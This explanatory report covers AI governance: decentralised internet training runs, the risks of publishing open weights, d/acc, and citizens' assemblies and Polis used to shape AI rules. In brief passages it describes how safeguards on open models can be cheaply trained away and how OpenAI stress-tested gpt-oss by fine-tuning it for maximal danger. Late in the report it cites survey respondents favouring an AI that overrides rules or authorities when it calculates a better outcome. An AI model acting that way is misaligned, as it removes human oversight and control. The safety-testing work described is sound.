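Voluntary adoption can be slow even when the problem is compatibility. In 1995, the Task Force first specified IPv6, a system with far more internet addresses, but only about half of Google's users now connect through it. Companies gained little from switching while everyone else still used the old system. *Into the Future with the Internet Vendor Task Force*, a critique of the process, blames the "long and painful" rollout on a gap between the people who design standards and those who run networks.

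Safety standards can succeed without a law if customers or insurers insist on them. American insurers and shops have long favoured electrical goods tested by an independent laboratory, because a faulty product can burn down the buyer's house. AI companies' customers have a similar interest in products that do not leak their data. They have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack may prefer a product with fewer safeguards.

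The Task Force now faces this problem in AI. In 2025 it set up a working group to design a standard way for websites to state whether AI developers may train on their content. Developers need a common format to read these statements, and rough consensus may well produce a good one. But a developer that ignores the statements gets more training data than one that respects them.

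## Training AI models on computers scattered across the internet

Engineers needed little more than mailing lists and ordinary computers to write the internet's standards, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which usually belong to one company. If volunteers cannot match that, bottom-up development can only adapt the models that companies choose to publish. Several groups have tried to train models on computers pooled over the internet, and in March 2026 one of them announced a model with 72 billion parameters.

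### Why training usually happens in one place

A company that trains a model divides the training text among many chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Each chip calculates how to change the model's parameters so that the model better predicts that chip's share of the text. The chips then average their results, update the model and start on the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

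An ordinary internet connection is far too slow to send a full model update after every training step. Suppose several sites train a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. One full update is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. At 100 megabits a second, a site needs 11,200 seconds, or about three hours, to send it. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the site would spend 35 years sending updates. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a similar calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, the result was 5,000 years.

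Breakdowns are another problem. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the others at each step, so one failure stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Meta owned the machines and could replace a broken one and restart, but a volunteer may switch off a computer and never come back.

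### Sharing less often and sending less

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes an influential method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing anything. Each site then sends only the difference between its copy and the one it started from. The sites average these differences, apply the average to the shared model and begin again from the result. With eight sites, the method worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

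The copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. On the same trend, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce the same model.

Compression cuts the data further. The developers of Covenant-72B, the model announced in March 2026, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shrank each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates, so small but persistent changes were eventually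 sent.

For the 70-billion-parameter example, these methods reduce the uploading time from decades to days.

| How a site shares | Size of each upload | Time spent uploading over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 140 GB | 35 years |
| Every 500 steps | 140 GB | 26 days |
| Every 30 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | 1.9 GB | 6 days |

With DiLoCo, every site still needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. The start-up Pluralis Research instead splits the model among participants, each of whom holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, sending one such result would take about 5 seconds at 100 megabits a second, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis redesigned the layers to produce results 100 times smaller,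 which cuts the sending time to 0.05 seconds.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across separate computers. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. Each computer can generate attempts on its own, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to improve an existing Alibaba model.

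### The main runs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The table uses it where neither the developers nor Epoch AI gave a figure.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, with up to 14 sites at once |
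| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Node0 (Pluralis, September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | The public, with over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (Templar, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight top-end GPUs; at least 70 participants, about 24 at once |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | The public, with 330 machines, about 60 at once |
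| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Pluralis's community of contributors |

The September 2026 run was mainly a test of new software, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

Covenant-72B is the most capable of these models for which Lidin and colleagues give comparable scores. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

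Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind, but a competitor, 0G Labs, disputes this. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 with the phone company China Mobile. But 0G Labs was only starting a public version of that run in March 2026, and training a larger model does not necessarily take more computing, because the amount also depends on how much text the model learns from.

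Prime Intellect and Nous Research have both since put more effort into improving models that other companies had trained. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research treats Consilience as proof that the method works and turns to smaller experiments and to a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The result was Hermes 4.3, which Nous Research says in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that it finished entirely on its own scattered network. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. In both cases the most expensive stage had already taken place in a company's data centre.

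### How open were the open runs?

Participants could work on Covenant-72B without Templar's approval. Templar's software scored each participant's update by whether it improved the model's predictions, and rewarded useful work through Bittensor, a blockchain network. If an update helped more with random text than with the participant's assigned text, the participant got a negative score, which discouraged people from copying one another. On average, 24 participants sent updates in each round, and the software used about 17 of those updates.

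But a server with eight B200s, the GPUs that Templar expected, costs several hundred thousand dollars. Participants also needed very fast connections. After every 20 minutes of training, they spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Downloading 17 updates of 2 gigabytes each in that time takes nearly 4 gigabits a second, which few homes have. (Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits a second per node, at which the downloads alone would take about nine minutes. The limit may have applied to each GPU.)

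People could join the Pluralis-8B training run with much cheaper equipment. They needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming computer has, along with 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a good internet connection. The run worked well even as people came and went, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. It processed text at 63% of the speed of a data centre with the same computing power.

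Pluralis kept much more control over the machines than Templar did. A company server admitted each machine, assigned it a part of the model and could shut it out later by not renewing its credentials. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model, and averaged the updates, only on its own machines. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without a central organiser. Pluralis must also have held the whole model, because it had machines working on every part, even though Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds all the weights.

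### A thousand times less computing

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not narrow this gap much, since it used less than twice as much computing as Consilience.

The gap had been closing, though. Since 2020, the largest scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year and leading models about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the scattered runs would catch up around 2031. Epoch AI thinks better compression could make runs of that size technically possible, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips.

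One estimate of how much computing such a network could provide is based on two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model like the original GPT-4 from 2023. Bitcoin's computers cost about $30 billion, and an AI network with that much equipment could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than any leading model had used by the end of 2025. Bitcoin attracted that investment because it pays people for computing. An AI network would also have to earn enough to pay its contributors, while competing with data centres that do the same work more efficiently.

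*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a supporter's opinion article in Fair Observer, claims that every major objection to scattered training has been answered, including those about cost and scale. It says Pluralis-8B ran on thousands of GPUs, but the run used 330 contributors' machines. The 2026 runs did show that home computers can train a useful model together, but they were still far too small to compete with the leading companies. The three 2026 runs in the table also fall well short of 20-fold growth. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), other developers on Bittensor announced a trillion-parameter run in April. Completing it on enough text would bring the trend much closer to 20-fold growth.

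Bottom-up development probably cannot produce a leading model this decade, but it may produce good models that trail the leaders by a few years. Epoch AI expects the gap in ability to be smaller than the gap in computing power suggests, because chips and training methods keep improving for everyone.

### Lending a computer and having a say

Contributing a computer to a training run does not give someone a say in what is trained. Pluralis chose its model's design, the training text and the date training stopped. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. A contributor who wanted more languages could only withdraw, and someone else would have taken their place, because far more people wanted to join than Pluralis could admit.

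Nous Research writes that its network runs "with no human intermediary" because software on a blockchain coordinates the machines. The software can assign and check work, but Nous Research announced which models the network would train next. The company also approved the computers in the early test phase, according to *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Token voting could give contributors a formal say, but it would have the weaknesses that SingularityNET's merger exposed.

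Bittensor had a public quarrel over this in April 2026. Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, left the network weeks after announcing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of using his authority to regain control over Covenant AI's part of the network, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre". Bittensor's token fell by 15%, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Covenant AI could leave with its work because it had published the model, much as programmers can fork an open project. The people who had lent their servers played no comparable role in the dispute, although many presumably held the token.

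Scattered computers can also belong to a single owner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer might spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites because no single site has enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect their own data centres from communities that train over the internet, though DiLoCo would help both.

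### No later vote can recall a model

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Covenant AI released its final model and several earlier versions under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Even if every participant in the training run later voted to withdraw the model, people who had downloaded it could keep it. They can also train away any safeguards, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

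Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 a year, and there is a 5% chance that researchers will discover within the year a way to misuse it that would do 1,000 worth of damage. Waiting a year gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 50, so waiting is worthwhile. But if a similar model is already public, waiting avoids almost no damage, because criminals can use that one. Every developer can then argue that its own release adds little risk, even when the releases together add a lot. The unilateralist's curse implies that the most optimistic developer determines when models of this kind become public.

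OpenAI tested this argument when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers first trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it remained weaker than o3, a model OpenAI had not published, and added at most a little to what other open models could already do in biology. That was a reasonable case for releasing gpt-oss, but it is a poor guide to later releases, because adding little to what open models can already do is less reassuring each time the best of them improves.

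*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an alternative to publishing a model's weights, in which participants train and run a model together but nobody ever assembles all of its weights. The network regularly changes the parts of the model in ways that cancel out when the parts run together, so parts collected at different times would not fit together. Participants could in principle vote to restrict or retire the model. But a dissatisfied contributor could not take a copy and leave, a freedom that attracts many people to open models. An organiser with machines in every part of the network, like Pluralis, might still be able to keep a copy.

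Scattered training could also weaken the kind of control that Glenn's proposed UN agency would need. Epoch AI warns that rules that rely on finding large data centres will not cover models trained without them. This is mostly a future problem. Covenant-72B had about two dozen participants at a time, whose servers would mostly fit in one room, so scattering them did little to hide the run. Its training also used only about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could pass that threshold in about seven weeks.

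The runs of 2026 also advertised for participants, and each had a central point where a government could intervene. Pluralis itself admitted each machine, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage from one American company, Cloudflare. Later projects may have fewer such points. In its September run, Pluralis already let contributors' machines send results directly to one another, whereas earlier these had passed through central machines.

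### Buterin's case for defence

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "d/acc", an influential reply to people who want to concentrate control over AI. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that programmers can prove secure. People who are harder to harm have less need for an authority to decide who may use powerful tools.

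Buterin worries about that authority as much as about the tools, because anyone with sole control of a superintelligent AI might never have to give up power. He ran nine Twitter polls asking people to choose between a ten-year delay in advanced AI and a monopoly by one group, which in some polls was an international body. In every poll, most respondents chose the delay. His followers don't represent humanity as a whole, but their preference for waiting over control by a single institution is awkward for both camps.

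Computer security provides the best recent evidence for d/acc. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems searched widely used software for flaws. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that were already in the software. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so volunteers who maintain free software can use them without a company's permission.

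Developers can also make open models less dangerous before publishing them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than it takes to undo ordinary safeguards. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so filtering protects less well against people who can look that information up.

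Keeping a model closed has not prevented misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its closed model Claude to break into several organisations. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts. Nobody could have done that if the hackers had been running an open model on their own computers.

The main question is whether defences can spread before dangerous abilities do. By late 2026 the strongest open models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the best closed ones. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, although many users install fixes late, and network operators have failed for 25 years to filter out false addresses. By contrast, installing better ventilation in the world's schools and hospitals would take many years. Buterin's argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than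 for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill very many people before any defence was ready. For models that could seriously help with such weapons, the case for delaying publication is stronger than the case for openness.

Buterin has moved some way towards this view. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a way to pause AI in an emergency if milder measures such as legal liability were not enough. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all such computers or none, so the three bodies could not favour one company or country. He would exempt consumer hardware, so home GPUs like those in Pluralis's runs could keep training.

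## Citizens' deliberation, from assemblies chosen by lottery to an AI model's rules

Buterin's polls on delaying AI reached only people who followed him on Twitter, who could answer with one click. In principle, a citizens' assembly avoids both problems because its members are chosen by lottery and hear from experts. The UN could convene an assembly before governments vote, and an open project could ask one to write rules for its software. Members of the public have already helped write rules for training an AI model.

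### One hundred people for the whole world

The first citizens' assembly for the whole world met online in late 2021 to discuss climate change. The civil society organisations that ran it began by using an algorithm to pick 100 points on the globe. The algorithm used NASA's data on population density, so crowded areas were more likely to be picked (Global Assembly, *The Core Assembly*). China and India got 18 points each and the United States five. The points fell in 49 countries, according to an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

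An organisation near each point then looked for a few people willing to take part. This produced a pool of 675, from which a second lottery chose one person for each point. The organisers wanted the final group to match the world's population by gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

In practice, recruitment was less random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, but some members called their recruiter a friend. Covid lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and one recruiter in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

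Even a perfect lottery would have missed many people. A group that makes up 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, has a 37% chance of getting none of 100 seats (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 seats, which the organisers hope to reach one day, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Very small populations would still usually miss out. None of the lottery's points fell in the Pacific islands, which rising seas threaten more than almost anywhere. Leaving aside Papua New Guinea, these islands have 11 votes in the General Assembly, but their roughly 3 million people would have about a 70% chance of getting no seat even in an assembly of 1,000.

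The members spent 68 hours together over eleven weeks, with help from translators. On 1 November 2021, some of them read out a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*. They called for governments to uphold the Paris Agreement, for citizens to help enforce it, and for severe destruction of the environment to become a crime.

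*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the declaration. Guterres praised the assembly, but governments had done much of their negotiating before the conference opened. The organisers had also chosen not to seek formal UN backing because they feared that powerful institutions would take over the process. Nobody had promised to respond to the declaration, so it was easy to ignore. About 70% of members expected at the start that the assembly would make at least a considerable difference, but only a little over half did after the conference.

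### How opinions change over a weekend

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change when they learn about a subject and discuss it. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants don't have to agree on a text, so a deliberative poll can include many more people than an assembly.

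In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys given before and after the discussions but didn't take part in them, so the researchers could check whether opinions would have changed anyway.

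| Share who agreed, before and after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not told | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should use them if the user is told and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Chatbots should use the user's online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
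| Chatbots should say they are bots in every answer | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

Discussion made people warier of secret uses of their data and less keen on constant reminders that they were talking to a machine. The countries still disagreed afterwards. Brazilians were twice as likely as Germans to favor letting chatbots use people's online activity, so a single worldwide rule would have to go against opinion in one country or the other.

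Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, but only about 9% of the people first interviewed took part. The researchers adjusted the results for age, gender and education, which cannot correct for how interested people were in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas the Pew Research Center had found three months earlier that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Pew did not ask about other chatbots, but their use can hardly explain so large a gap. Still, participants who had and had not used chatbots generally held similar views, and the remaining differences mostly narrowed during the discussions.

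In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents, programs that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, and 503 people in India and the United States deliberated, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Participants in both countries also wanted agents to suit the user's culture, and to ask about it instead of guessing from location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

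According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, there was still only a plan to raise funds for a global citizens' assembly on AI. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that the climate assembly's successor began in January 2026 with 105 members, but its subject was food. National and regional assemblies have made more progress with AI. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

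### How Polis looks for agreement

Assemblies and deliberative polls need experts, moderators and participants who can spare a weekend or more. Polis, an open-source program, collects opinions from thousands of people who never meet. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's by clicking "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can respond to a statement by writing a better one but cannot reply to it directly, which leaves little room for quarrels.

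The software records each person's votes as numbers, such as 1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and 0 for passing. It then places people on a map so that those who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into groups, without needing data on anyone's politics or occupation.

Polis finds statements with broad support by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 80% of participants are in group A and 20% in group B. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B agree with a statement, it has the support of 74% of all participants but scores only 0.09. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36.

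| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 60% | 70% | 62% | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote because the larger group likes it so much. Polis ranks Statement 2 much higher because most people in both groups can accept it.

The software also has to allow for statements that few people have seen, so it adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes before calculating the share of agreement. If three out of three people agree, the share is 4/5, or 0.80, while 90 out of 100 gives 91/102, or about 0.89. A new statement therefore cannot reach the top of the list with just three agreements.

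Multiplying the groups' shares of agreement favours statements that nobody minds. "AI should be helpful" might score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, but a developer would learn almost nothing from it. Multiplying also gives an organised minority a near-veto. If a campaign persuaded a tenth of the participants to vote alike, the software might treat them as a separate group. If only 5% of that group agreed with a statement that 90% of everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.045. A small, unorganised minority gets much less protection. If ten people in a group of 500 strongly object to a statement, they lower its agreement in that group by at most two percentage points.

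### What Taiwan did with the results

Taiwan is the best-known user of Polis. It is not a UN member, so it has no vote in the General Assembly. In 2014, students occupied its parliament to protest a trade agreement with China. Civic-minded programmers then worked with the government to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online and in meetings.

In 2015, vTaiwan used Polis to discuss Uber, whose drivers carried passengers without taxi licences. Participants at first split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but some of the statements they added drew support from both sides, including one that urged the government to make taxi companies match Uber's quality. The government later created a new category of taxi that customers book through an app and that does not have to be yellow. Uber left Taiwan for two months in 2017 after heavy fines, then returned, working with licensed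 car-rental companies.

By 2018, vTaiwan had discussed about two dozen issues, and the government had acted on roughly 80% of them. Most of the issues concerned the digital economy, where ministers had few settled positions. Officials could ignore the results, which Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, considered its main flaw.

In March 2024, Taiwan's government held an online assembly on AI and false information. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid responses. It recruited 447 of the respondents, who met in groups of about ten. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go forward. Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information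 Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, they were similar in age, gender and place of residence, but 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who work with digital technology.

The participants wanted large platforms to regulate themselves better and the government to supervise them more strictly. Some suggested suspending AI systems that spread false information until someone had reviewed and improved them. In April the ministry discussed their views with major technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to a government evaluation centre. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires advertising platforms to disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people).

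Tang presents the assembly as the government's response to fraudulent advertisements, but the ministry describes a less direct connection. The assembly's four discussion topics covered regulating platforms and using AI to protect the accuracy of information, and none was specifically about fraud. The ministry says the results "correspond to" a bill the cabinet had proposed. The assembly probably made the law easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it caused the law.

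### Tang and Weyl's argument

Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, who helped develop quadratic voting, make the wider case for these methods in their 2024 book *Plurality*. They want technology that helps people with different views and backgrounds work together. They reject both a future in which experts use powerful AI to run society and one in which individuals deal with one another only through markets and cryptography.

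Tang and Weyl argue that elections collect too little information. A voter chooses among a few candidates every few years and cannot say why, or suggest anything else. Computers can now collect the opinions of millions of people in their own words and find proposals that opposing groups both support. Tang and Weyl see disagreement as a source of such proposals. A rule for taxis that satisfies Uber's customers and its competitors is more likely to survive the next election than one that a narrow majority forces through. Sifry, Siu and Tang (2025) likewise argue in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive or effective government, and that citizens need other ways to take part.

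Tang and Weyl wrote *Plurality* from the bottom up by giving up their copyright, publishing the text online and letting contributors propose and vote on changes. But their best examples come from a state, where elected ministers could turn the results into law.

The argument works best when there is a compromise that people have not found yet. It is weaker when the choice is between two incompatible options, such as building AGI or not building it. Polis could show that everyone wants AI to be safe, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a company that wanted to build AGI anyway.

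### From public statements to training principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles called the constitution. The model produces two answers to a request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of the workers who usually rate a model's answers.

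The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans who had some familiarity with AI and roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each. Most of the statements they voted on were uncontroversial, although Polis found two groups with different opinions.

Four researchers then turned the results into principles. They removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those that scored high across both groups, and combined similar ones. They also had to reword the statements, because the training method compares answers. For instance, a demand that the AI should not be racist had to become an instruction to choose the less racist of two answers.

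About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so their constitution took neither side.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age, disability and religion. On contentious topics, it was also more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse.

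These results show that a company can use public input without making its model less capable, but not that the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet checked how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. In its own tests, such a model followed prohibitions better than positive instructions. That matters here because the public's principles were positive instructions more often than Anthropic's were.

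*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This objection is partly unfair, since a statement needed support in both groups, not just from most participants. But neither group corresponded to a particular religious or ethnic minority, and a minority spread across both could easily lose. People outside the United States had no vote, though many use Anthropic's models.

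### Did the public shape the rules of 2026?

In March 2024, Anthropic announced that the constitution for its Claude 3 models included a new principle, drawn from the public process, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The rest of the public's constitution remained an experiment.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains how Claude should act and why. The company said it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it described no new public vote. The public may still have had some influence through the earlier work, but nobody can trace a passage in the new document to a set of votes.

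In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to act. Participants ranked several possible answers to the same request and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. The two rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed the Model Spec where some disagreements pointed to a problem, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025).

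OpenAI did not accept every change that participants' answers suggested. It kept its limits on political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass manipulation, and put off allowing erotic writing for adults. These may be sensible decisions, but while the public could point out disagreements, OpenAI alone decided how to resolve them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback among the influences on the document and describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control". In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, explaining that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions run out. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2026 rules appear to rest on a new public vote, so the clearest effects of public input are still Anthropic's principle on disability and OpenAI's 2025 edits.

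The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular international surveys on AI, and Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*. In these surveys, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. A company that simply did what the public asked might therefore reduce the public's control, which is a good reason to let people discuss such questions before they answer.

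### Who chooses the question

The people who choose an assembly's question can determine much of its answer. The Global Assembly had to discuss how humanity could address the climate crisis "in a fair and effective way", which assumed that there was a crisis. About 40% of its members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis or that they did not know whether it was. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions. They also found no deep criticism of capitalism, perhaps because the expert committee had favoured measures that governments could take within five years. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates.

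Companies have the same power over their own consultations. Meta's participants discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should build them. This is what Lazar and Pascal mean when they say that democratic input falls short of democratic control. The share of participants with a positive view of AI also rose in all four countries. They may have learned more about it, but when a chatbot maker helps to run an event, there will always be a question about whether it influenced participants' views.

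Independent reviewers can check the briefing papers, as an advisory committee did for Meta's event. A more thorough solution is to let citizens choose the topic. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lottery has decided each new assembly's topic since 2019. Polis gives participants some of this control because they write most of the statements, although the organisers still choose the subject and usually supply the first few statements.

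### Small groups speaking for large ones

The public doesn't elect the members of a citizens' assembly and can't vote them out. In a global assembly of 100, each person on Earth has about a 1 in 80 million chance of a seat. Supporters reply that everyone has the same chance, which is not true of becoming a diplomat or owning tokens. The members are also supposed to resemble the public, so people outside the assembly can expect that someone with a life like theirs has heard the evidence.

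That reply depends on who accepts the invitation. Organisers can pay members, provide translators and lend equipment, as the Global Assembly did, but they cannot make an uninterested person care. *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (Connected by Data, 2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where practitioners warned that public engagement may reach only people who already have the interest, time and money. They also noted that technical language puts people off, and that the word "citizen" can seem to exclude immigrants and refugees.

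The political theorist John Dryzek, who wrote the foreword to Curato and colleagues' evaluation, thinks critics should compare the Global Assembly with the alternatives rather than with an ideal. In his view, the UN's public consultations on its development goals were haphazard and had little effect, and campaign groups mostly come from rich countries. This is a good defence of holding another assembly but a weaker one of giving an assembly power, because a group can be more representative than a conference of campaigners and still be too small to decide for everyone.

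Some supporters would rather start locally. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) calls for cities and regions to involve the public in decisions about AI. A city can act on its residents' recommendations about cameras or school software, but it has no power over a laboratory in another country, so others still want a global assembly. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* cites more than 200 climate assemblies as evidence that deliberation can help where governments have failed.

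### Nobody has to obey

Governments and companies can praise an assembly and then not act on its proposals. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" and accepted 146, but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

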